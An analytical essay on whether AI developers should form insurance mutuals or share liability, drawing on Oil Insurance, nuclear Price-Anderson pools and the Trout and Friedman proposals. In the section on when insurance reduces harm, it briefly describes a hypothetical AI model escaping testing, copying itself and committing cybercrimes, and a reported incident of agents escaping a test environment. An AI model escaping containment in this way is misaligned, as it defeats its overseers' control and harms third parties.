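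Oil Insurance was already short of money when Hurricanes Katrina and Rita struck the Gulf of Mexico in 2005. It had lost $1.2 billion in 2004, about as much as its shareholders' equity at the end of 2001. Insurance Journal (2005) reported that S&P was not alarmed, because members were contractually bound to repay that amount by 2009. The mutual then lost another $2.8 billion in 2005, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2007).

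Oil Insurance's members were creditworthy, but their promised payments were spread over five years, while the owners of damaged platforms and refineries needed cash much sooner. Insurance Journal's *S&P Affirms OIL’s ‘A-‘ Rating, Off CreditWatch; Outlook Stable* (2005) reports that S&P expected the mutual to bridge the gap by raising money in the capital markets. The mutual's rating had still fallen from A+ in January of that year to A-, despite its members' creditworthiness.

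Oil Insurance also halved the shared limit for one event, from $1 billion to $500 million, so members were repaying the largest losses in the mutual's history while getting less protection against the next storm.

Nine members left OIL on January 1, 2007. They had held about 12 percent of the weighted assets, according to Insurance Post's *OIL to lose 9 members at 1/1*, and together faced a $200 million bill for leaving, according to Insurance Insider's *OIL leak costs ex-members $200mn*. Twelve percent of the 2005 losses alone would have been $336 million. They had presumably paid part of their share already, but the exit charge may also not have recovered all of it.

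The Royal Gazette's *OIL loses 13 shareholder members* reported that thirteen more members left within months. One lost its eligibility through a merger, and the other twelve, nine of them utilities, chose to leave. Their exit charges totaled more than $100 million. Membership fell from 83 at the end of 2006 to 61.

The utilities had a particular reason to leave. They shared the oil companies' losses from the hurricanes, which also pushed up energy prices. Higher prices increased most oil companies' income just as their premiums rose, but very few utilities benefited in this way, according to i-law. A regulated utility usually needs its regulator's approval to charge customers more, so it could not easily recover the higher cost of fuel or insurance.

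An AI mutual could divide in a similar way. If an accident led governments to restrict one kind of model, developers that sold another kind might gain customers while those that sold the restricted kind lost them. Members that owed equal shares of the bill would then differ greatly in their ability to pay.

The exit charge raised money but did not stop members from leaving. After the departures, S&P put the mutual's rating on watch for a possible downgrade, according to Insurance Insider's *OIL on negative outlook after departures*. But the leavers' payments helped Oil Insurance recover. Miller, in *OIL strikes it rich*, credited those payments and low claims for the mutual's second year of income since 2005.

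Under pressure from members, Oil Insurance then changed who paid for storms. It raised the shared limit to $750 million, effective June 2007, and created separate categories for onshore and offshore property exposed to Atlantic storms. By 2013 the whole membership shared only the first $300 million of Atlantic storm losses each year. Members with exposed property paid for losses above that amount, and those with onshore property did not pay for offshore losses.

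The mutual also agreed in advance that if another region had a single windstorm loss of $750 million, or $1 billion of such losses over five years, similar restrictions would automatically apply there from the next policy year. Members would then not have to negotiate over who should pay while some were still repairing their plants.

Losses from named storms in the offshore Gulf had nearly split the membership. Fewer and fewer companies shared them, and eventually Oil Insurance stopped covering them. In the press release mentioned earlier, it said that demand had declined as companies chose to bear the risk themselves or insure selected assets commercially. Two thirds of the members it surveyed thought the mutual should not offer this cover. This history suggests that the less exposed members of an AI mutual would not keep paying for correlated losses indefinitely.

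### Results since the overhaul

The smaller mutual has generally done well. Oil Insurance Limited (2015) reported net income of $731 million for 2014 and declared a $400 million dividend. In 2016 it lost $62 million on insurance, but its investments brought overall earnings to $210.4 million (Oil Insurance Limited, 2017).

Intelligent Insurer's *Profits slide at OIL as mutual welcomes five new members* (2021) reported that Oil Insurance Limited lost $675.6 million in 2018, then made $1.03 billion in 2019 and $467 million in 2020. Investments provided $420 million of the 2020 profit. The mutual paid a dividend despite the 2018 loss, which an insurer that had to rebuild its capital from new business would be unlikely to do. Oil Insurance could count on its members to repay the pooled part of that year's claims.

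The premium plan does not, however, protect the mutual if its investments fall or several members become unable to pay at the same time. S&P later raised Oil Insurance's rating to A and called its capital and earnings "extremely strong", according to Insurance Insider's *OIL’s FSR upgraded to A on strong earnings and capital*. Oil Insurance has therefore shown that a mutual can survive large losses and the departure of many members, but it still had 61 members after the worst year. A pool of five developers would find it harder to absorb the loss of a quarter of its membership.

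### Price instead of inspections

Oil Insurance checks applicants' safety records, but the 2013 rules did not require engineering inspections. Marsh listed the lack of an inspection requirement among the advantages of membership. Nuclear Electric, in contrast, inspects plants and can penalise those that fall short.

The premium did little to replace inspections, because two refiners with the same assets and cover paid the same amount even if one had many more accidents. Members were due to vote in September 2013 on a proposal to adjust each company's premium according to how its claims over five years compared with the average. This would have restored a feature that the mutual had dropped.

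A member's cost from an accident depended mostly on which option it had chosen. If a member with a 2 percent share of the pool had pooled everything and then suffered the $260 million loss in the table, it would pay the $10 million deductible and about $5 million as its share of the pooled loss, or 6 percent of the damage in total. Under the retrospective plan it would pay about $113 million, or 43 percent. The retrospective plan therefore gave the member a much stronger financial reason to be careful, without requiring site visits.

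Even with insurance, energy companies still have reasons to prevent accidents. A refinery that burns down stops earning money, and although its owner may have bought cover for that elsewhere, it still faces deductibles and disruption. An AI developer might lose much less from an accident that harmed someone else, especially if it could keep selling the model. To have a comparable incentive, it would then need to bear a larger share of its own liability losses or be inspected more closely.

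The retrospective plan suits losses that are severe but do not bankrupt the member, because the member must be able to repay its share afterward. This is a weakness in a model for AI, since a developer facing tens of billions of dollars in claims might fail, leaving the mutual to cover the loan as well as the pooled loss.

### Mutuals for third-party liability

Because Oil Insurance covers so little third-party liability, energy companies formed separate mutuals to cover it. US gas and electric utilities founded Associated Electric & Gas Insurance Services (AEGIS) in 1975, after liability insurance became scarce. AEGIS still insures utilities and has expanded beyond its membership by underwriting in the Lloyd's of London insurance market.

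Oil Casualty Insurance followed in 1986. It offered energy companies cover for claims against their directors and officers, and excess liability cover, which pays only once a claim exceeds their other insurance. PropertyCasualty360's *Energy Industry Taps Bermuda Capacity* (2002) gives figures for Oil Casualty and Oil Insurance at the end of 2001.

| End of 2001 | Oil Insurance | Oil Casualty |
|---|---|---|
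| Main cover | Property and pollution | Excess liability, directors and officers |
| Members | 63 | 65 |
| Total assets | $2.8 billion | $884 million |
| Shareholders' equity | $1.3 billion | $376 million |

Oil Insurance Limited and Oil Casualty had nearly the same number of members, but Oil Casualty, the liability mutual, had less than a third of the equity. Oil companies had built a large pool for their own property but a much smaller one for their liability to others. This may be partly because many of them could also buy liability cover commercially or pay claims themselves. Still, Oil Casualty is a closer precedent for the liability cover that AI developers lack, though it is much less impressive than Oil Insurance Limited.

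S&P downgraded Oil Casualty from A- to BBB+ in 2006, concerned that the mutual depended heavily on reinsurance, sold a single line of business to a narrow industry, and offered high policy limits relative to its premiums (PropertyCasualty360, 2006). Marsh described Oil Insurance in 2013 as not reliant on reinsurance, because its founders had wanted an alternative to the commercial market. Oil Casualty, by contrast, would have had to cut its limits or ask its members for much more money if its reinsurers had become unwilling to cover energy liability.

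Oil Casualty survived the downgrade and published audited accounts for the year to November 2021 in its *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2022). Its successor appears to be Everen Specialty, whose chairman described property, casualty and reinsurance businesses in The Royal Gazette. The company had moved well beyond liability cover for the industry that founded it, which made it less dependent on the single line of business that had worried S&P. An AI liability mutual might also want to diversify, but it would first have to persuade its members to use their capital to cover risks that were not their own.

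## The case for a mutual owned by AI developers and backed by an insurance mandate

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, December 2025) is the most detailed argument for an AI mutual. Trout proposes that governments require the few leading developers to carry roughly $2 billion or more of insurance against named catastrophes, and encourage them to set up a mutual to provide it. His goal is safety rather than compensation. He sets aside the usual benefit of insurance, spreading a loss among many payers, and asks only whether buying insurance would make accidents rarer or less severe.

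Trout has a possible conflict of interest. He is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops standards, audits and risk models for insuring AI, according to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an article he wrote with two of its founders, Dattani and Kvist. A mandate would probably increase demand for these products. Trout says that he finished the research before joining AIUC and that the company did not fund the paper, which two AI policy and safety organisations supported. He also sees little reason for governments to intervene in insurance for small and medium product failures, the market that AIUC and similar start-ups serve, so not all of his conclusions suit his employer.

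### When insurance reduces harm

Trout starts from an ideal firm that is rational, well informed and able to pay for any harm it causes. If the law makes it liable for that harm, it spends on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of damage. Real firms spend less because of what he calls distortions, such as fierce competition or overconfidence.

Insurance then pushes safety spending in both directions. Moral hazard reduces it, while the insurer's inspections, conditions and pricing increase it. If C is the ideal level of care, D the shortfall caused by distortions, M the reduction from moral hazard and R the increase from the insurer's efforts, then:

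- care without insurance = C − D
- care with insurance = C − D − M + R

Insurance makes the firm more careful only if the extra care its insurer requires (R) is greater than the care it drops because it is insured (M). Suppose a developer should spend $100 million a year on preventing catastrophes but spends $60 million because it is racing its rivals. Once insured, it would cut this to $50 million, but its insurer requires another $30 million of testing, so it spends $80 million, $20 million more than before. If it had already been spending the full $100 million, the insurer could at best have restored what the developer cut because it was insured.

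Trout gives no real values for these quantities and describes his findings as qualitative. His framework can therefore show where an insurer could help, but not that a particular insurer would do enough.

He finds the most room in catastrophes that harm people other than the developer's customers. Customers can abandon a chatbot that keeps making mistakes, which gives the developer a commercial reason to fix it, but outsiders have no such influence. One of his examples is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. Seven months after he published this example, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The incident was similar in kind, though not necessarily in cost.

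### What keeps developers from being careful enough

The usual argument for compulsory liability insurance is that firms may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. Trout relied on this argument in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), but by 2025 he had concluded, to his surprise, that it was not the main problem. He asked which developers could survive a liability of $20 billion, about the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while smaller start-ups might fail. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between because they might be able to raise the money from investors.

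The $20 billion figure estimates how much insurance could exist, not how much damage AI could do. A $200 billion disaster might still bankrupt most developers, but insurance would cover too little of it to change their incentives much. Trout also doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, and he thinks other pressures matter more.

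One reason developers may spend too little on safety is the race for market share. Making a model more reliable attracts customers, but research on a rare catastrophe may never do so, and a start-up that falls behind could lose its investors. An insurer has no stake in which policyholder wins, so it can hold all of them to the same minimum safety standard. Trout cites press reports that leading firms rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence suggests that developers spend too little on safety, but it does not measure the shortfall.

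Safety research also has high initial costs, and competitors can often copy the results, so each developer has a reason to let another pay for it. Each has the same reason to let others pay to protect the industry's reputation, since one company's accident could turn the public and governments against all of them.

The last pressure is overconfidence. Founders of start-ups tend to be unusually optimistic, and the founder who builds the most powerful system fastest may also most underestimate its dangers. Insurers have more experience with rare disasters, and regulators make them plan for some. Under EU rules, for example, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive a year of foreseeable losses with 99.5 percent confidence. But overconfident founders are unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily, which is one of Trout's main reasons for a mandate.

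### Why Trout prefers a mutual

Sharing ownership does not by itself remove moral hazard. Suppose a test costs one developer $10 million a year and reduces its expected accident losses by $30 million. Without insurance, the developer would run it. If the developer belonged to a mutual of five equal members that covered all of its losses, its share of the reduction would be only $6 million, less than the cost of the test, so it would prefer to skip it. The other four members would together bear the remaining $24 million in expected losses if the test were skipped, so they would want to make the developer run it.

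A commercial insurer would save the whole $30 million and would want the test too. The case for a mutual therefore depends on whether it would be better at getting the test done, and Trout gives several reasons to expect that it would.

When a mutual makes its members safer, they keep the savings. A commercial insurer that does the same for its customers may have to pass the savings on, because a competitor can offer them a lower price. The members also know the technology, so their engineers are more likely than an outside underwriter to notice that a test is superficial. Trout suggests lending some of these engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies have done with their own joint bodies. Finally, a developer may care more about its peers' disapproval than about a letter from an insurer.

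Members would also share the gains from safety research. If a $50 million project reduced each of five members' expected losses by $20 million, no member would pay for it alone, but together they would save $100 million. Trout expects a mutual to fund work such as testing for dangerous capabilities and controlling untrustworthy AI agents. He does not expect it to fund speculative new ways of building AI that are irrelevant to its members' existing products.

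Another advantage is that members elect the mutual's board, which Trout sees as the closest practical equivalent to letting developers vote on one another's behaviour. Such a vote would help even if all the developers mean well, because when each decides alone whether a system is safe to release, the most optimistic one can cause a disaster. If five developers each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their errors were independent, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one would release it. If release required a majority vote, the chance would fall below 1 percent. In practice, their errors would probably be related, and an insurer's board would decide on cover rather than on releases.

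Economists broadly accept that mutuals suffer less from moral hazard, and Trout notes that even sceptics of regulation by insurance think specialised insurers can reduce losses. It is harder to show that monitoring by members has prevented accidents. Trout points out that the commercial pool American Nuclear Insurers already covered plants' liability at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, and takes this as a sign that mutuals work better. But utilities had owned a property mutual since 1973, so the accident is weak evidence for either kind of insurer.

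### How the mandate would work

Trout compares the mandate he wants with one that he thinks would achieve little.

| | The weaker mandate | Trout's preferred mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | A wide variety of harms, many of them small | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
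| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for the catastrophes that the law names |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including captives | Insurers rated, for example, A or better by AM Best; no captives |
| Likely result | Insurers compete on price and wait for claims | One specialised insurer studies the risks in advance |

The named catastrophes could include attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, failures of critical infrastructure, and harm from the widespread use of AI agents. Insurers usually exclude some of these, so a law that merely required "AI insurance" would probably leave those uncovered.

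The high limit is meant to make the insurer study the risk more carefully. When insurers enter a new market, they often sell small policies and learn from the claims. They can't do this if the first claim could cost $2 billion, so they have to model how an accident might happen. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million already receive disproportionate attention. Covering only a few large developers also makes it affordable to examine each one closely.

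Trout would ban captive insurers because the largest technology companies could otherwise satisfy the mandate by insuring themselves. Their captives would be unlikely to challenge the parent company's optimism or fund research that helped its competitors. Without the largest companies in the mutual, smaller developers might also be unable to find insurance.

Developers could then choose to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them. Governments would threaten to make commercial insurers form a joint underwriting association if developers did not, and the association would probably charge much more. Trout ranks the association second for safety because its owners would gain less from preventing accidents than a mutual's would. Either insurer would almost certainly have a monopoly, which he regards as an advantage because no competitor could copy its research or win its customers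 with looser requirements.

He also suggests requiring the insurer to search regularly for new threats, since insurers have handled known risks much better than those that surprised them, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001. AI Frontiers published a similar proposal to adapt the annual data call of the federal terrorism insurance programme, which combines underwriting with a kind of war game.

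### Price and supply

Trout's price figures come from conversations with insurers, so they are closer to informed guesses than to quotes. He reports that a few specialist insurers might cover up to a few hundred million dollars per developer, at an annual premium of about 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit. He expects that insurers won't offer coverage much beyond $500 million.

For comparison, he puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit, and premiums for cover against technology companies' professional errors at 0.3 to 3 percent. At 6 to 10 percent, a $500 million policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. Insurers typically aim to pay out 40 to 60 percent of their premiums in claims, so this price would make sense if they expected to pay out the full limit about once every 17 to 42 years. Insurers also charge extra when they are unsure of a risk, so they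 may expect lower losses than this.

Trout's mandate would therefore require at least four times as much insurance as he thinks the market would provide. He sets the requirement that high to push developers into a mutual. But if neither a mutual nor a joint underwriting association were ready when the mandate took effect, developers might have to stop work for lack of insurance, which Trout wants to avoid. It is also unclear whether a handful of developers could fund a $2 billion payout themselves.

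The largest developers could easily afford the premium. Even at 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, a small fraction of what Anthropic expected to raise from its share offering and private sale. The price alone would therefore not change their behaviour much. A 20 percent surcharge for poor safety would cost $40 million, which a developer might willingly pay to release a model a month earlier. Like Nuclear Electric, the mutual would influence its members mainly through its ability to refuse cover that they must have by law.

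*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a later paper by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, is more cautious about the mutual. The group of more than thirty includes two of AIUC's founders and Aon's Kevin Kalinich. The paper lists a mutual of frontier developers as one of several tools that might help with catastrophic risk, along with special liability rules, government backstops (which CSIS also recommends) and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens.

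### Whether members would charge themselves enough

The developers who own a mutual would also pay its premiums, so they might set premiums too low. Trout proposes requiring the insurer to have a high financial rating, which he thinks would make it take its solvency seriously and resist pressure from its members.

That would help, but a rating measures whether an insurer can pay claims, not whether it charges enough in advance. AM Best counts Nuclear Electric's right to bill its members in its favour, and S&P gave Oil Insurance credit for money that members still owed. An AI mutual might therefore earn a high rating with low premiums if its members were rich and had promised to pay after a loss. This would defeat much of Trout's purpose, because he wants developers to pay for the risk of a catastrophe every year, before one happens. A rating agency would also have little claims data to check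 the mutual's estimate of the risk against.

Overconfidence makes the problem worse. Trout wants insurers involved partly because founders underestimate rare disasters, but in a mutual the same founders would help choose the board. Members who distrusted one another might correct for this, since each would want the others to pay for the risks they created. But if they all believed the danger was small, nobody on the board would have a reason to object.

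Governments could add safeguards that do not depend on the members' judgement. They could set minimum premiums, require independent directors, or make the mutual buy some reinsurance so that a reinsurer, with its own money at risk, would also have to assess the danger. Trout suggested in 2024 that regulators control premiums to stop a monopoly insurer from overcharging, and they could use the same power to set a mutual's minimum premiums.

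### Low standards under a negligence rule

Trout himself warns of another danger, that one member's safety improvement could increase the mutual's payouts. Under a negligence rule, a developer owes damages only if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts often judge this by comparing the developer with the rest of the industry. If one member invents and adopts a much better way to contain AI agents during testing, courts may start to treat the other members as negligent for not using it, and the mutual would then have to pay for more of their accidents.

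An insurer that covers the whole industry has a reason to help careless members reach the usual standard, but less reason to raise that standard. It might even oppose improvements. A mutual could have a stronger incentive to oppose them, because its owners are the companies that a higher standard would expose to lawsuits.

Trout proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Better safety methods then reduce the mutual's costs without making other members easier to sue. Strict liability also makes legal manoeuvres less useful, such as having lawyers keep damaging evidence from being disclosed. Critics say some cyber insurers encourage this practice. Trout adds that a monopoly insurer might still raise standards under a negligence rule if the risks were very high or unpredictable.

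The mandate would not change the liability rule, and in the 2025 paper Trout mostly avoids choosing one. In 2024 he recommended making developers strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophic AI incidents, so that victims could claim only from the developer, up to a cap well above what it could pay. He suggested that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would not make developers more careful. Legislators who adopted the mandate but kept negligence as the liability rule would therefore get a weaker version of his proposal.

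He also considers whether insurers would lobby to restrict liability. He replies that lawyers for injured people would oppose them, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of US liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. These replies are less reassuring for a mutual, because AI developers would control it and could also lobby for themselves.

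### Private oversight in place of public regulation

If a mutual seemed to be keeping developers safe, governments might feel less need to build their own expertise. Trout calls this concern "very warranted" and says that it needs a separate paper. He replies briefly that private and public oversight can support each other. An industry may police itself better when it fears government intervention, and insurers sometimes develop measures that governments later require. US car insurers, for example, lobbied to make airbags compulsory.

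These examples show that the two can coexist, but not that they would in this case. Trout wants the mutual to become the centre of the industry's self-regulation, with government approval and some protection from competition law on safety matters. A government that had delegated so much could less credibly threaten to intervene, particularly if most people who understood the technology worked for the developers or their insurer. In his article with Dattani and Kvist, Trout also argues that it will be hard for regulation to keep up with AI, which could encourage legislators to leave the work to insurers. In 2024, however, he wrote that liability and insurance could not fully replace regulation.

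Nuclear Electric does not have to enforce safety alone, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a reactor down. Trout himself says the regulator's power to revoke licences is important when pressure from within the industry fails. An AI mutual would need the support of a comparable agency, with its own inspectors and access to the developers' systems, to deal with a danger that all its members preferred to ignore.

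## The case for making AI developers liable for one another by law

Trout's mandate would make each developer insure against its own accidents. Legislators could instead make developers pay for one another's accidents and let them decide how to prepare for the cost. The Price-Anderson Act has imposed a similar duty on US nuclear reactor operators since the 1970s, and a recent proposal would extend the idea to frontier AI.

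### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when insurers offered at most $60 million of cover against claims from the public and companies were reluctant to enter an industry in which a single accident could ruin them. The act limited the industry's liability for an accident to $560 million, with insurance paying the first $60 million and the federal government promising the other $500 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace this promise with assessments on every large reactor. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report drafted for the NRC to send to Congress, dates the end of the federal promise for large reactors to November 1982. By then the country had 80 large reactors, and the industry's own money exceeded $560 million.

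The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts that are available today.

| Source of money | Who pays | Most it provides for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | American Nuclear Insurers, under the site's policy | $500 million |
| Second layer | Operators of all 95 participating reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same operators, up to 5 percent more | About $750 million |
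| Anything further | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The Price-Anderson Act makes the operator responsible for all damages that courts award to the public, a rule called channelling. A farmer with contaminated land doesn't have to find out whether the utility, its builder or a valve manufacturer made the mistake. After a severe release, the operator also gives up most of its legal defences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The farmer then has to show only the damage, its cost and a causal link to the radioactive material.

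If an accident did $5 billion of harm to the public, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) would pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors would pay the remaining $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors on the other side of the country would owe about $470 million. If the company at fault had only one reactor, it would owe $47 million, the same as any other owner of a single reactor. Safety records would not affect the assessment.

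Operators would pay this bill over two years, because the law limits the charge to $24.7 million per reactor per year. eCFR's *Title 10*, the online text of the federal energy regulations, still gave that figure in August 2026. If an accident used up the whole second layer, operators would pay about $2.3 billion a year for more than six years. The yearly limit protects them from having to find a large sum at once, but it could also delay compensation for victims.

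ANI is a joint underwriting association of US insurers and reinsurers, and the only pool that sells nuclear liability insurance in the country. Its $500 million limit covers a site's whole lifetime, so paying for one accident leaves less cover for later ones. ANI also administers the second layer, which operators fund entirely, according to ANI's *Insurance*. In 2025 the average premium was about $1.5 million per site, or 0.3 percent of the policy limit. The insurers Trout spoke to would charge an AI developer at least twenty times that rate. ANI has more than sixty years of claims history, and operators, rather than its members, would owe most of the cost of a major disaster.

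Under the act, the NRC can extend the system to new reactors until December 31, 2065, and reactors already in it keep their protection for as long as they operate.

### What the act has paid for

No accident has reached the second layer. The largest claims came from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when insurers had $140 million available. They paid about $71 million, of which $42 million went to claimants and $29 million to expenses. Insurers had money ready for pregnant women and families with young children by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised them to leave the area. Adjusters advanced living expenses to families that left, and the insurers later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The last of the litigation ended in 2003.

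Arceneaux and colleagues report that ANI received claims over 243 alleged incidents from 1957 to 2018, and that insurers paid about $522 million in total. Some of that money came from policies that the act does not require. This record is good evidence that an insurance pool can pay people quickly after a moderate accident. But none of the companies has ever been billed for a competitor's disaster, so we can't tell from the record how they would react.

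The government has at least prepared for operators that refuse to pay. Each year an operator must show the NRC that it could meet its assessment, for example with a letter of credit, government securities in escrow, or accounts showing it could raise the cash within three months. If it doesn't pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf and then has a claim on all of the operator's property. If the operator hasn't repaid the NRC after 120 days and the NRC thinks it can afford to, the NRC can suspend the reactor's licence and eventually end it. In the standard contract from 1977, which eCFR reproduces, insurers also promised up to $23.25 million towards operators' unpaid shares for any one accident.

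Even if every operator paid, the money might run out. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates of the worst accidents from plants seeking to renew their licences, and the economic damage outside the plant ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion. The highest estimate is more than three times what the act guarantees. Congress has committed to consider further relief, but the act doesn't say where the money would come from. Critics call the liability limit a subsidy because operators don't bear the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims can rely on the guaranteed money, whereas ordinary lawsuits might pay them later or not at all.

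### Friedman's proposal

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) proposes that when a frontier AI developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the others should have to pay the rest. Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, based the proposal on state insurance guaranty associations, which pay a failed insurer's policyholders by charging the surviving insurers.

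Friedman's main concern is that developers are judgment-proof. Trout considers this a secondary problem, but he was asking which developers could survive a liability of about $20 billion. Friedman has in mind much larger losses, which he compares with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He also hopes that shared liability would slow the race between developers, and that developers would respond to new dangers faster than regulators can.

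In the simplest version of such a law, other developers pay only once the developer at fault can pay no more. Suppose a developer that can raise $40 billion causes $90 billion of harm. It pays the $40 billion, and its rivals pay the remaining $50 billion. The developer would lose everything with or without the law, so the law gives it no less reason to be careful.

Friedman also considers making rivals start paying earlier, for instance once damages reach a fixed sum or when an official decides. If rivals had to pay everything above $20 billion, the developer in the example would keep $20 billion it would otherwise lose. That could be worthwhile if its bankruptcy would interrupt important safety work or put its staff and models in the hands of a less careful owner. But it creates moral hazard. One of his remedies is to make the rivals' money a loan the developer must repay, much as Oil Insurance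 does with its retrospective plan.

All the other frontier developers would share the bill. Friedman discusses how to define this group in his full paper and treats it as an open design question in a shorter summary, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*. Price-Anderson uses a simple physical test, under which only reactors of at least 100 megawatts owe assessments. Even that test has odd results. The Congressional Research Service describes a NuScale plant design with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. The plant could produce more than 460 megawatts and still owe nothing to the second layer.

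A test for which AI developers must pay would be harder to write. One based on the amount of computing used for training would miss a developer that built a dangerous model more efficiently. Friedman criticises safety rules with a fixed size threshold for this reason, and the criticism also applies here. US authorities might also struggle to collect from a developer in another country.

Each developer would pay in proportion to its riskiness. Friedman suggests estimating this from its computing power, the number of parameters in its models (the adjustable values that a model learns in training) and its revenue from AI products. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects bank deposits, also charges banks by a formula that combines measures of risk. Basing shares on risk is meant to let a developer reduce its share by becoming safer.

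However, Friedman's three measures mainly capture size. A developer that doubled its spending on safety tests would still owe the same amount, while one that lost customers would owe less. Size may be a reasonable guide to how much harm a developer could do, but it is a poor guide to how careful the developer is. A formula that rewarded care would need something like inspection results, which somebody would have to collect.

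### Why developers might form a mutual in response

Friedman expects developers to set up a mutual to protect themselves against their new liability. He points out that many of the largest US law firms jointly own mutuals, although they compete for clients and can buy insurance elsewhere. A developers' mutual could sell basic cover to members that met minimum safety standards and more cover to those that went further. He also expects developers to agree to accept outside audits and share alignment tools, which detect or restrain dangerous behaviour by AI systems. He suggests exempting such cooperation from antitrust law.

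Trout and Friedman therefore propose different ways to create a similar institution. Trout would have governments specify the insurance and approve the insurer, whereas Friedman would have them impose the liability and let developers choose the cheapest way to reduce it. That freedom is an advantage if developers know more than officials about what makes AI safer. But developers could also choose to form no mutual and hope that no rival has an accident.

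A mutual would spread these costs less than one might expect, because the law would already make the same few developers pay one another's unpaid damages. It could set money aside in advance, buy reinsurance, and cover part of each member's own liability so that the member's rivals had to pay less often. Its most valuable function might be organising inspections.

But without an insurance mandate like Trout's, a careless developer could keep operating after the mutual refused to cover it, and the members would still have to pay for any catastrophe it caused. A government could adopt both rules, and Friedman presents his proposal as one that works alongside others. Shared liability would then give members a reason to threaten to refuse a careless developer coverage, and the threat would be serious because the mandate would bar uninsured developers from operating.

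### How much monitoring is worth

Suppose there are five frontier developers. One of them has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that leaves $50 billion of damages unpaid, and each of the other four would owe 25 percent of that sum. Each of the four can then expect to pay:

25% × $50 billion × 1% = $125 million a year

Suppose that monitoring the risky developer would reduce the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.8 percent.

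| | One payer | All four payers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost without monitoring | $125 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Expected cost with monitoring | $100 million a year | $400 million a year |
| Value of monitoring | $25 million a year | $100 million a year |

If monitoring costs $60 million a year, none of the four will pay for it alone, because each would save only $25 million. If they split the cost equally, each pays $15 million and comes out $10 million ahead. So they should act jointly, but each would still prefer the other three to do it. If one drops out, the others can pay $20 million each and still gain $5 million, while the one that dropped out gains the full $25 million. If two drop out, the remaining two would have to pay $30 million each and would give up.

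A mutual could solve this problem by charging every member for monitoring as part of its premium. The same problem would arise with the alignment tools that Friedman expects developers to build and share. Even so, some monitoring is better than none, and without shared liability the four have no direct financial stake in the unpaid $50 billion, which would fall entirely on the victims.

Price-Anderson creates a much weaker incentive. The operator of a single reactor can owe at most about $166 million for an accident elsewhere, including the surcharge. At the same probabilities, which would be alarmingly high for a reactor, monitoring would be worth about $330,000 a year to that operator. Operators have other reasons to worry about one another's plants, such as how the public and the NRC would react to an accident. If they do monitor one another well, the assessments are probably only a small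 part of the reason.

The example also leaves out how the four would get access. The risky developer was never going to pay the $50 billion, so with an exhaustion trigger the new law doesn't change its incentives. Any extra pressure has to come from its rivals, and liability alone gives them no right to inspect its systems. They could offer to accept the same inspections themselves, or pay the developer to allow them, since monitoring would save them up to $100 million a year. A deal would be possible if monitoring cost $60 million to run and caused the developer $20 million worth of delays, but not if the developer believed that a delay would lose it the lead in a market worth hundreds of billions.

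### Whether the other developers could pay

A quarter of $50 billion is $12.5 billion, nearly eighty times the most an operator owes per reactor under the second layer's basic limit. Some technology companies could pay that much, but Anthropic might find it difficult even after its share offering, given its heavy spending commitments.

If each of the four developers could raise only $5 billion before failing, the victims would get $20 billion instead of $50 billion. Each developer's expected cost would fall from $125 million to $50 million a year, and monitoring would be worth only $10 million to each. Together they would save $40 million, less than the $60 million the programme costs. Making developers liable for one another therefore compensates victims less, and gives developers less reason to fund monitoring, when they cannot pay their shares in full.

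The law could also ruin careful developers because of another developer's accident. Congress addressed this danger in the nuclear industry by capping what operators owe each year. Arceneaux and colleagues concluded that the companies they studied could afford yearly assessments of $20 million to $50 million, apparently per reactor, and today's cap is near the bottom of that range. An AI law could similarly spread $12.5 billion over ten years, but victims would then have to wait unless a bank or the government advanced the money.

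Developers might also have to pay during an economic slowdown. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it slowed the economy and insurers suddenly withdrew. Developers that depend on investors for cash would then have trouble raising it when they owed the most.

### Careful firms, careless firms and lost customers

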